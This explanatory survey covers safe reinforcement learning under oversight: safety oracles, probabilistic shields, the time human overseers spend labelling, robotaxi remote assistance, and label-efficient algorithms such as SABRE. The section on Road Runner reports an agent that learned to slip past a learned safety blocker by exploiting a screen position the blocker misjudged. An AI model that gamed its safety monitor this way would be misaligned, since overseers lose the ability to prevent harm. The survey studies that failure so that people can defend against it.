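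Numerical ratings don't necessarily give the learner finer information. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rated the risk of software agents' actions from 0 to 3. Repeated ratings matched exactly 91.5% of the time and were within one point 91.7% of the time. Almost every disagreement was therefore by two points or more, which is hard to explain by slight differences in how strictly people used the scale.

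### A safe correction exists now and at the next step

If the agent starts in a doomed state, like the car at 20 m and 13 m/s, the oracle has no safe correction. A single missed unsafe action can also put the car in a doomed state, and correct labels afterwards won't prevent the crash.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that in some applications, the fallback policy could end the episode early or hand control to an expert. But stopping isn't always safe. For example, a drone can't safely switch off in flight.

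The correction must also leave a safe action available afterwards. Suppose a drone needs three units of charge to land, hovering uses one unit per step, and the oracle's only correction is to hover. With four units left, hovering is safe because the drone can still land. With three units left, hovering is unsafe, although nothing goes wrong during that step. If the agent keeps proposing unsafe manoeuvres, the oracle will keep making the drone hover until it has too little charge to land, and the drone will crash even though the oracle blocked every unsafe proposal.

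### The correction arrives in time

When the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it can travel another 7.5 m before it must brake, which takes 0.75 seconds. An overseer who takes one second to react will recognise the danger correctly but still fail to prevent the crash.

The oracle can allow for this delay by intervening earlier. With instant braking, the car can stop within 20 m from any speed below about 12.6 m/s. With a one-second delay, the limit falls to about 9.3 m/s. The learner then cannot use speeds that would be safe with a faster oracle.

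Saunders and colleagues slowed down their Atari games so that a person could intervene. They point out that inherently fast tasks can't be slowed down, and that slowing down a computer task might make learning take too long.

Programs can also respond too late. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) explains that the number of possible futures often grows exponentially with how far ahead a controller looks. Looking further ahead can therefore prevent one kind of mistake but make the correction too slow.

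### A correction can be safe but bad for the task

An oracle's correction can be safe but unhelpful, such as making a robot vacuum cleaner stay still when it should be cleaning. The agent can learn to avoid this correction by proposing a better safe action, but only if the oracle allows that action. If the robot is in a corner and the oracle blocks every action except staying still, each correction leaves it in the same state. It then stays there without failing, but learns nothing more about cleaning until someone moves it.

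### When every action carries some risk

Suppose that at each step, a gust of wind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking a drone down, whatever the drone does. No policy is certain to avoid failure, so the strict safe set is empty. A strict oracle would have to reject every action and would have no safe correction to give.

The safe set is often empty in mathematical models of real systems. Wang and colleagues note that if random disturbances have no upper limit, there is always some chance of leaving the safe region. Even when the safe set isn't empty, a strict filter may be impractical because it blocks actions with only a tiny chance of causing failure later.

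The usual solution is to allow some probability of failure. But even if the risk at each step is limited, the risk over a long run can be much larger. If each step independently has probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | Failure within 100 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Within 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | almost certain |
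| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If an agent runs forever with a constant risk of failure, it will eventually fail, however small the risk. A designer therefore has to limit the length of the run or make the risk fall quickly enough over time.

Many filters check each decision separately. The filter in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, would have at least a chosen probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. The filter recalculates this probability at each step and ignores the risks already taken. If the filter allows a 1% risk of failure and the agent takes a new 1% risk at every step, the agent has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

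When no action meets the limit, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the safest action available. It also considers a relative limit, which compares each action with the safest one and therefore always allows at least one action. But a relative limit can be too strict in safe situations and too loose in dangerous ones. For example, a filter that allows up to twice the lowest possible risk blocks an action with a 0.3% risk when the safest action has a 0.1% risk, but allows one with an 80% risk when the safest has a 40% risk.

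### Why no perfect oracle exists for a limited risk

A limit on the total risk of a run avoids the accumulation problem, but an action's label may then depend on what the agent did earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take either a safe action or one with a 10% risk of failure. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. The agent's total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if it takes one of the optional risks and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if it takes both.

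With a limit of 20%, the risky action at the second stage is acceptable only if the agent avoided the one at the first. A filter that uses only the current state has no record of that earlier choice, so it must either always block one of the risky actions or allow an agent to take both. For the same reason, the best policy under such a limit may depend on the past as well as the current state, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes.

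Even an oracle that remembers the past can't always be perfect. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state decision process in which no filter can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. A filter can do both when the limit is zero.

The proof can be illustrated with a coin toss. After seeing the result, the agent chooses between a safe action and a reckless one that always causes failure. Its probability of failure may be at most 50%. An agent that is reckless only on heads, or only on tails, fails half the time and so stays within the limit, but one that is reckless on both always fails.

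Suppose the coin lands on heads and the agent proposes the reckless action. The filter has no information about what the agent would have done on tails. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy of being reckless only on heads. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action on tails, which interferes with the acceptable policy of being reckless only on tails.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An *optimistic* filter assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that didn't arise. It allows the reckless action whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an agent can exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* filter assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations, and it blocks the action in both cases. In their experiments, the pessimistic filter allowed the same actions as a strict filter.

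A *saturated* filter chooses in advance, for example by allowing the reckless action only on heads. It keeps every agent within the limit, and it can't allow any further policy without breaking that guarantee. Heck and colleagues work towards such a filter, starting from one that allows only the safest actions. They then add choices that agents have proposed, keeping each addition only if the worst possible agent would still stay within the limit.

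The filter can be extended this way while it is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could switch after the coin toss to a version that allows the reckless action for whichever side the coin landed on. Each version on its own would respect the limit, but the agent would fail every time.

Another approach is to have the agent plan its risks. *ProSh* (2025) gives each state a *risk budget*, which is the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. The average budget remaining after each step must approximately equal the budget before it, and some policy must be able to stay approximately within the budget. In the coin example, ignoring discounting, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the toss, it could assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, or the reverse. This assignment would determine which reckless action the filter allows.

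## Human overseers as the oracle, and what they cost

A person can act as a safety oracle without a written definition of harm or a model of the dynamics, but has to watch the agent. Saunders and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure carefully how much watching this takes. They also tested whether a neural network could take over from the person after a few hours.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

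The experiment used three Atari games. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it meant shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it meant losing a life on the first level.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of training, the overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. The researchers stored every state and proposed action, labeled by whether the overseer had blocked the action.

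They then paused the game and trained an image-recognition network on these labels to predict which actions the overseer would block. This network, the *Blocker*, replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of training, and the game returned to full speed.

The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold lets fewer unsafe actions through but causes more needless blocks. Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

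The Blocker did not learn how the overseer chose corrections. In Pong, the correction was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its choice. The Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score, so the agent had at least one action available even if every action was dangerous.

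The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not seen before. Some had different network designs, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously received rewards from the researchers for entering the forbidden zone. A few hours of one person's time could therefore protect many agents, at least when the boundary is as simple as a line on a screen.

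### Why penalties could not replace the Blocker

Penalizing an agent heavily for every catastrophe may not remove the need to block its actions after the first few hours. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that still received penalties after the overseer left but could carry out any action. In two of the three games, Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but their rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

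In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new experience. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties, and further training can gradually change how it behaves near the zone. It then has to enter the zone again to relearn that doing so is bad. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

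The agent also chose its actions partly at random, which could have explained the repeated catastrophes. To separate the two causes, the researchers counted how often an agent protected by the Blocker tried to enter the zone.

| Attempts per game | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions chosen partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always chosen | 0.079 | 0 |

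Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. A Blocker therefore must stay in place as long as the agent is learning, even if the agent has behaved well for a long time.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder because the unsafe behaviour also increased the agent's score. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Dying is like the "reckless" action in the three-action example.

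An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for the first 16 million frames. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked different from the others. The agent found this weakness without any information about the Blocker, by trying many actions at random and having the reward reinforce the ones that the Blocker didn't stop.

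The researchers then looked for mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained it, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. However, they only knew that the labels needed checking because the agent had already died many times. They suggest that the overseer could return for further labelling sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

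### How many hours it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t × N,

where t is the time per label and N is the number of labels. Most labels are of safe actions, which by themselves cannot teach the Blocker what a catastrophe looks like. If the Blocker needs N_cat examples of catastrophic actions, and the agent proposes one catastrophic action in every ρ observations, the formula becomes

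C = t × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per label, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The total labelling time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Oversight took little human time only because the agent started out incompetent. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and proposed catastrophic actions only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had proposed them this rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 111 days without a break.

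Harder games also take longer to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They considered 0.1 seconds the shortest realistic time per label. Even at that speed, labeling all the frames would take about 2,800 hours.

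| Case | Time per label | Labels | Overseer's time | Working weeks of 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 s | 20,000 | 4.4 hours | 0.1 |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 s | 12 million | 2,700 hours | 67 |
| 100 million frames, fastest labelling | 0.1 s | 100 million | 2,800 hours | 69 |
| 100 million frames, labelling as slow as in Pong | 0.8 s | 100 million | 22,000 hours | 556 |

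An agent that learns faster can make this problem better or worse. It reaches every part of the game sooner, so there are fewer frames to watch, but it also stops proposing catastrophic actions sooner, so each example takes longer to collect. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the leftmost barrier, where it was safe from penalties, and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

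### Asking an easier question

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the time per label to about 0.1 seconds by having the overseer label only whether the agent was in an obstacle. Detecting a failure is easier than judging an action in advance. The agent also learned a model of the dynamics and used it to predict its next several states, and a group of Blocker networks checked whether any of those states was catastrophic.

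Labelling took about 3 hours for a sliding puck and a two-jointed arm, and about 5 hours for a four-legged robot, all simulated. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is roughly 110,000 to 180,000 labels, compared with 20,000 in Pong. The total time was about the same as in the Atari experiment, but the labels helped prevent catastrophes that the earlier scheme could not. In one task, the puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, and a version of the earlier scheme intervened too late to protect it reliably. The new method almost eliminated catastrophes.

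Xu and colleagues also made catastrophes more common during labelling. They hid the penalties, so the agent did not quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and started some runs close to an obstacle. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings while the overseer collects examples. They point out that the overseer could instead stop the agent just before it enters the obstacle. But then the overseer has to predict the collision, which is the harder judgement the method was designed to avoid. They also suggest using records of past accidents.

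### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula includes the overseer's time but not the delay to the agent. If an agent normally acts 15 times a second and the overseer needs 0.8 seconds per action, training must run 12 times slower while the overseer is watching.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that the need for constant human vigilance limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way, because of fatigue, delays and expense. Liu et al. give this as a reason to remove the human from training, but they did not measure it.

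People's response times also vary a lot, which is a problem because an oracle has to be fast enough every time. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants told a robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake. They stopped mistakes in the first step of its task after about 5 seconds on average, but individual times ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 seconds. Mistakes in the second step happened later, and participants stopped them after about 15 seconds. The robot's mistakes were not dangerous, and people might react faster to a hazard.

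Some tasks also need a skilled overseer. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) asked people with different levels of experience why they took control of a robot exploring an area. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, although some stepped in earlier as they gained practice. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible if the worst outcome is wasted time, but if the robot is at the top of a staircase, an overseer who waits for an obvious sign will be too late to prevent a fall.

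The operator in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) had the more demanding task of stepping in when failure was imminent but still recoverable. For example, the operator took over when the robot's gripper began to open before it was lined up with the plate. This requires knowing when it will be too late to recover. The experiments relied on a single trained operator.

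Operators may find even clear instructions hard to follow. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator is supposed to leave the robot alone after a severe deviation until the attempt times out, and to demonstrate the whole task after five failures in a row. The paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow this procedure strictly in practice.

### Recent figures from robots and taxis

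Robots can now learn some tasks in far fewer steps than the Atari agents needed. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on tasks such as putting a pen in a bowl and unbuttoning a shirt, with at most 10,000 steps per task after 10 to 20 human demonstrations. One person can watch every step. But if an agent proposes a catastrophic action only once in 100,000 steps, a 10,000-step run has only about a 10% chance of including one, so a Blocker trained on that run would probably have no catastrophic examples to learn from.

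Researchers often report the share of steps during which a person controls the robot. In the experiments with the single trained operator, this share fell from roughly 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, a person controlled it for 18.1% of steps with the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues and 25.2% with the comparison method.

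These percentages understate how much of a person's time oversight takes, because the person has to watch even when the robot is in control. *UniIntervene* (2026) reduced human interventions by 57% compared with leading methods by training a model to detect unproductive exploration and guide the robot back, but that does not mean the person could leave for 57% of the time. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets a learned agent decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. If that backstop depends on a person noticing danger, someone still has to watch. Staying alert is probably also harder when the robot rarely needs help.

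Robotaxi companies avoid constant human monitoring by having cars send requests for help. According to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, Waymo has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles. That is about one for every 43 cars. If each car needed its own overseer, Waymo would need 3,000 people on duty at once. The assistants need a driving licence, training in US traffic rules, and drug and alcohol tests. A separate US-based team handles accidents and contact with the police.

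The number of cars per remote operator depends heavily on where the cars drive. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a report in a Swedish electronics magazine, says that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. According to the report, when a car requests advice, the operator makes a recommendation and the car follows it if its own software classifies this as safe. The operator therefore does not check every action, and the car will not request advice if its software wrongly classifies a dangerous situation as routine.

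A small team can also receive too many requests at once. Thubron, in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, reports that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars needed help that their requests overwhelmed the system, and groups of cars sat motionless at intersections. One assistant for 43 cars is enough only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

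### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues also examined when people intervene and what they do. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They controlled about 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and estimated how quickly the robot could reach its goal after each possible action.

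People tended to take over when progress had stalled. The robot's latest action was usually no worse just before a takeover than at other times, but over the preceding steps the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had moved further away. The instructions may partly explain this result, since participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. Stalled progress explains only some of the timing. A rule based on it identified 61% of interventions in held-out test data, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions.

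The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. In 83.0% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the expert policy would have, and in 30.1% the robot ended up further from its goal. After a correction, the robot needed on average about three times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action.

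These figures measure task quality rather than safety. If a person pulls the arm away from a glass it is about to knock over, the arm may end up further from its goal, and the correction would then count as bad. The study therefore does not show how often people miss unsafe actions or choose unsafe corrections. It does suggest that people supervising for progress often wait until the robot is visibly struggling, which would be too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

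Many methods train the agent to copy human corrections as if they were ideal. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the agent a bonus reward for each step under human control, which encourages it to explore what the person did without copying it exactly. But the bonus could also teach the agent to make mistakes that prompt a takeover. The researchers therefore train two value estimates and include the bonus in only one, so that it does not raise the value of those mistakes. With this method, the two-armed robot got the bottle into the backpack pocket in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for the same learner without the bonus.

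### Learning more from each intervention

An agent may repeat a mistake moments after a person corrects it, so the person has to keep correcting it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces a way to apply each correction to several future states.

Suppose a simulated car is heading for a parked truck. The program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action, and draws this path on the screen. The driver sees that the path ends in a collision and steers left. The program then records that steering left is better than driving straight, both in the current state and in the next four predicted states. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the mistake in states closer to the truck that the car never reached.

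For each of these states s, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the agent's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the agent's. The agent also learns to imitate the person's action in the state where the person actually took it.

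The method assumes that the same correction would still be right a few steps later. Steering gently left may avoid a truck from 20 m away but not from 5 m. Extending each correction to more future states covers more dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate. In the driving tests, four future states worked best.

In those tests, people controlled the car for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps, and the trained agent then completed 76% of new drives on its own. With the most successful competing method, people controlled the car for 4,900 steps and the agent completed 46%. The whole experiment took 12 minutes. Human drivers completed 95%, so even the better agent was still far from reliable.

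The tests had only five human participants, all students with driving licences and video game experience, and took place entirely in simulation. The program could use the simulator to predict the car's path, which is not possible on a real road. A simpler predictor, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, worked almost as well when a trained network acted as the driver. Cai and colleagues also assume that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, which the people in the robot arm study often failed to do. The predicted path makes danger easier to spot, but the person still has to check a new one every second.

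## How a learner can ask fewer questions

Many of the 20,000 labels in Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment probably added little, because the Blocker's training data already included similar frames. A learner that can identify which labels it can already predict needs to request only the others. Bennett and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, SABRE (safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning), and proved limits on how many labels it needs.

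### Asking only where the candidate rules disagree

SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules, each of which labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The set must include the rule the oracle uses. Each answer from the oracle eliminates the candidates that conflict with it.

Suppose an agent driving a vehicle must obey a speed limit it doesn't know. Each candidate rule has the form "speeds up to c are safe, and higher speeds are unsafe", with a different c. The oracle labels 10 as safe and 20 as unsafe, which leaves the rules with c between 10 and 20. These form the *version space*. They all label 8 as safe and 25 as unsafe, but some label 14 as safe and others label it as unsafe. The speeds between 10 and 20, where the rules' labels differ, are the *region of disagreement*. The agent may take an action only if every remaining rule allows it, so for now it can drive at 10 or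 less.

The agent can still ask about 15, because between episodes it can ask about any action in a state it has visited, even an action it never took. It can therefore find out that 15 is unsafe without driving at 15.

An agent learning a single speed limit could ask all its questions from one state, but a robot vacuum cleaner first has to find the situations it needs to ask about, such as a cord across the floor. It could pursue its usual reward, switch to its fallback policy whenever it is unsure, and ask about the doubtful cases it meets. Bennett and colleagues see two problems with this. The robot might rarely meet doubtful cases, so its knowledge of safety could improve very slowly. Its behaviour would also keep changing, and with it the distribution of examples, but existing proofs that limit the number of labels assume a fixed distribution.

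SABRE therefore learns what is safe before it learns the task:

1. It lists the policies that every remaining rule considers safe, and adds the fallback policy.
2. It gives the agent a reward of 1 in any state where the safety of at least one action is in doubt, and 0 elsewhere. It ignores the task's own reward for now.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to collect this reward, using only policies from the list.
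4. The agent runs this policy for a batch of episodes. The oracle then labels every doubtful action in the states that the agent visited.
5. After several repetitions of steps 2 to 4, SABRE returns to step 1 and makes a longer list.
6. Finally, the agent learns the task itself, still using only policies that every remaining rule considers safe.

SABRE makes one list of questions for each step in an episode. The labels from the first list show which first actions are safe. The agent can then take those actions to reach new states and ask about the second action, and so on.

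The agent never takes an unsafe action, however its training goes. The oracle's answers never eliminate the true rule, so the true rule allows any policy that all the remaining rules allow. Chance affects only how well the agent does its task.

### How the number of labels grows

The main theorem concerns an agent that should come within ε of the best safe policy's expected reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. If an episode has H steps and the agent has A actions, then apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, SABRE needs at most

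- episodes: K × H⁴ × (1/ε) × log(1/δ), plus the episodes that the reinforcement learning algorithm itself needs;
- labels: K × A × H² × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ).

K measures how hard the problem is. It grows with the variety of states that safe policies can reach and with the flexibility of the candidate rules.

If ε becomes ten times smaller, the first part of the episode bound becomes ten times larger, but the label bound grows only by a fixed amount. The speed limit shows why. If the agent always asks about the middle of the doubtful range, each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow a range of 10 to less than 0.1, and ten narrow it to less than 0.01. SABRE doesn't pick the middle, but with high probability each batch of labels at least halves how often the policy that collected it runs into doubtful states, until such states are rare enough to ignore.

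SABRE saves the overseer's time but makes the agent run more episodes, because the remaining doubtful states take longer and longer to find. Once only one episode in a thousand reaches a doubtful state, the agent has to run about a thousand episodes to find one more to ask about.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial world with four actions and five steps per episode. One path earns a high reward, but the agent learns about safety faster on another path that earns little. A third path is unsafe, and the fallback policy leads to a fourth that earns nothing. In 7,000 episodes, SABRE requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. If each step counts as one pair, that is about 70 labels, or roughly a minute's work at the speed of the Pong overseer. The agent learned a nearly optimal policy without taking any unsafe actions. An ordinary learning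 algorithm learned an equally good policy but took many unsafe actions during training.

The test favoured SABRE because its world was designed so that learning about safety first would help, and the candidate rules included the true one. The test also shows how loose the bounds are. The episode bound that Bennett and colleagues derive includes the factor H⁹S⁹, where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of hidden states. For a world of this type with 21 hidden states, that factor alone is more than 10¹⁸. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing how the numbers of episodes and questions grow, but not for predicting either number.

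### When the true rule is not among the candidates

Suppose the safe speed is 18 on a dry road and 12 on a wet one, but every candidate rule sets a single limit for both. After enough labels from dry days, all the remaining rules may allow 17. The agent will then drive at 17 in the rain, with no sign that this might be unsafe. Bennett and colleagues' safety guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates, which they call a major limitation.

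Adding more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but more of them will also fit the same answers, so more actions stay in doubt. This is a bigger problem with yes-or-no labels, which give little information about untested cases. If every possible labelling is a candidate, the agent learns nothing about other states from an answer about one, so it has to ask about everything.

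SABRE also needs a fallback policy that is known to be safe from the start. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, argue that this is unrealistic in many applications. For example, even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when the car is one metre from a brick wall and travelling at 100 km/h.

How serious this objection is depends on what the labels mean. If the oracle labels an action safe only when the car can still stop afterwards, an agent using SABRE never gets into a position where it can't stop. The agent could still get into such a position if the label covered only the next moment.

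Wachi and colleagues allow such short-sighted labels, but require more of the agent. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its actions from now until the end of the episode must be safe, not just the next one. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, needs no policy that is known to be safe. It makes other assumptions instead:

- The probability that an action gets the label "safe" depends on a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The agent has to learn the weights. Similar states and actions have similar features.
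- The agent knows a *conservative policy* that limits how far the state can move in one step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. The more the agent's actions differ from this policy's, the further the state may move.

Together, these assumptions limit how quickly a safe situation can become dangerous. For example, suppose the weighted sum can fall by at most 0.1 per step under the conservative policy, and 20 steps remain. If the sum is now at least 2 above the required level, the conservative policy will keep it high enough until the end. The conservative policy is safe here because of this margin. It does not have to be safe everywhere, since a car can also creep slowly towards a cliff.

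LoBiSaRL also tolerates random errors in the labels, which SABRE does not. Wachi and colleagues report that it was safer than existing methods in their experiments, without losing much reward. But the required margin grows with the number of remaining steps, so the method may be very cautious in long episodes.

### Why an agent may have to keep asking

A mentor who shows the agent what to do gives it different information from an oracle that labels actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent can consult such a mentor without causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

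The agent faces a sequence of T situations. In each one, it either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own.

Plaut and colleagues look for an agent whose regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows. Most learning theory allows the agent's total losses to keep growing as long as the average loss per step approaches zero. That goal is too weak here because small risks add up over a long run.

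The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. It can reuse the mentor's advice in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds at most L × d to the risk, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. They call this assumption *local generalization*.

Local generalization alone is provably not enough to let an agent ask rarely and stay safe. In the worst case, as the share of steps in which the agent asks its mentor approaches zero, its regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is certain to avoid one.

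The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. For example, suppose that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent faces a million situations. There are then 10,000 sections of equal width, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of its section and a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle, so its average risk is 1 in 40,000.

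An agent can't use advice about one section in any other, so if it asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action is almost harmless, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, which leaves it only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through the whole run.

The agent's chance of getting through the run depends on the number of sections. With a million sections, the average risk of a wrong action would be only 1 in 4 million, and the agent would get through the run about 88% of the time. The proof needs many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps. Such a number always exists if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

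### When a mentor can make an agent self-sufficient

This construction allows the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove the opposite result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

The *VC dimension* measures how simple a class of policies is. For policies with two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules with a single speed limit have a VC dimension of 1, because a rule can classify any one speed as safe or unsafe, but no rule classifies 20 as safe and 10 as unsafe. In the example with 10,000 sections, every combination is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000. In the general proof, the VC dimension grows without limit as the run gets longer.

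If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a small region, an agent can make both its regret and its rate of asking approach zero. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each of a finite list of candidate policies. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The second part checks whether the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor what to do. This limits the harm each mistake can do, because an action the mentor took in a similar situation cannot be far wrong.

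The total added risk is therefore at most about the number of mistakes times the harm of each. As runs get longer, the algorithm defines "similar" more strictly, and this product approaches zero. Without the check for similar situations, a single mistake could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues also show that without local generalization, the goal is impossible even for a simple class of policies.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor causes catastrophes, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to attempt an application that has no reliably safe mentor.

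### Choices that the agent cannot undo

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to earn reward in a decision process where some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent.

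Plaut and colleagues describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some earlier definitions of regret evaluate an agent only in the states it reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each follows its own path from the same starting state. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

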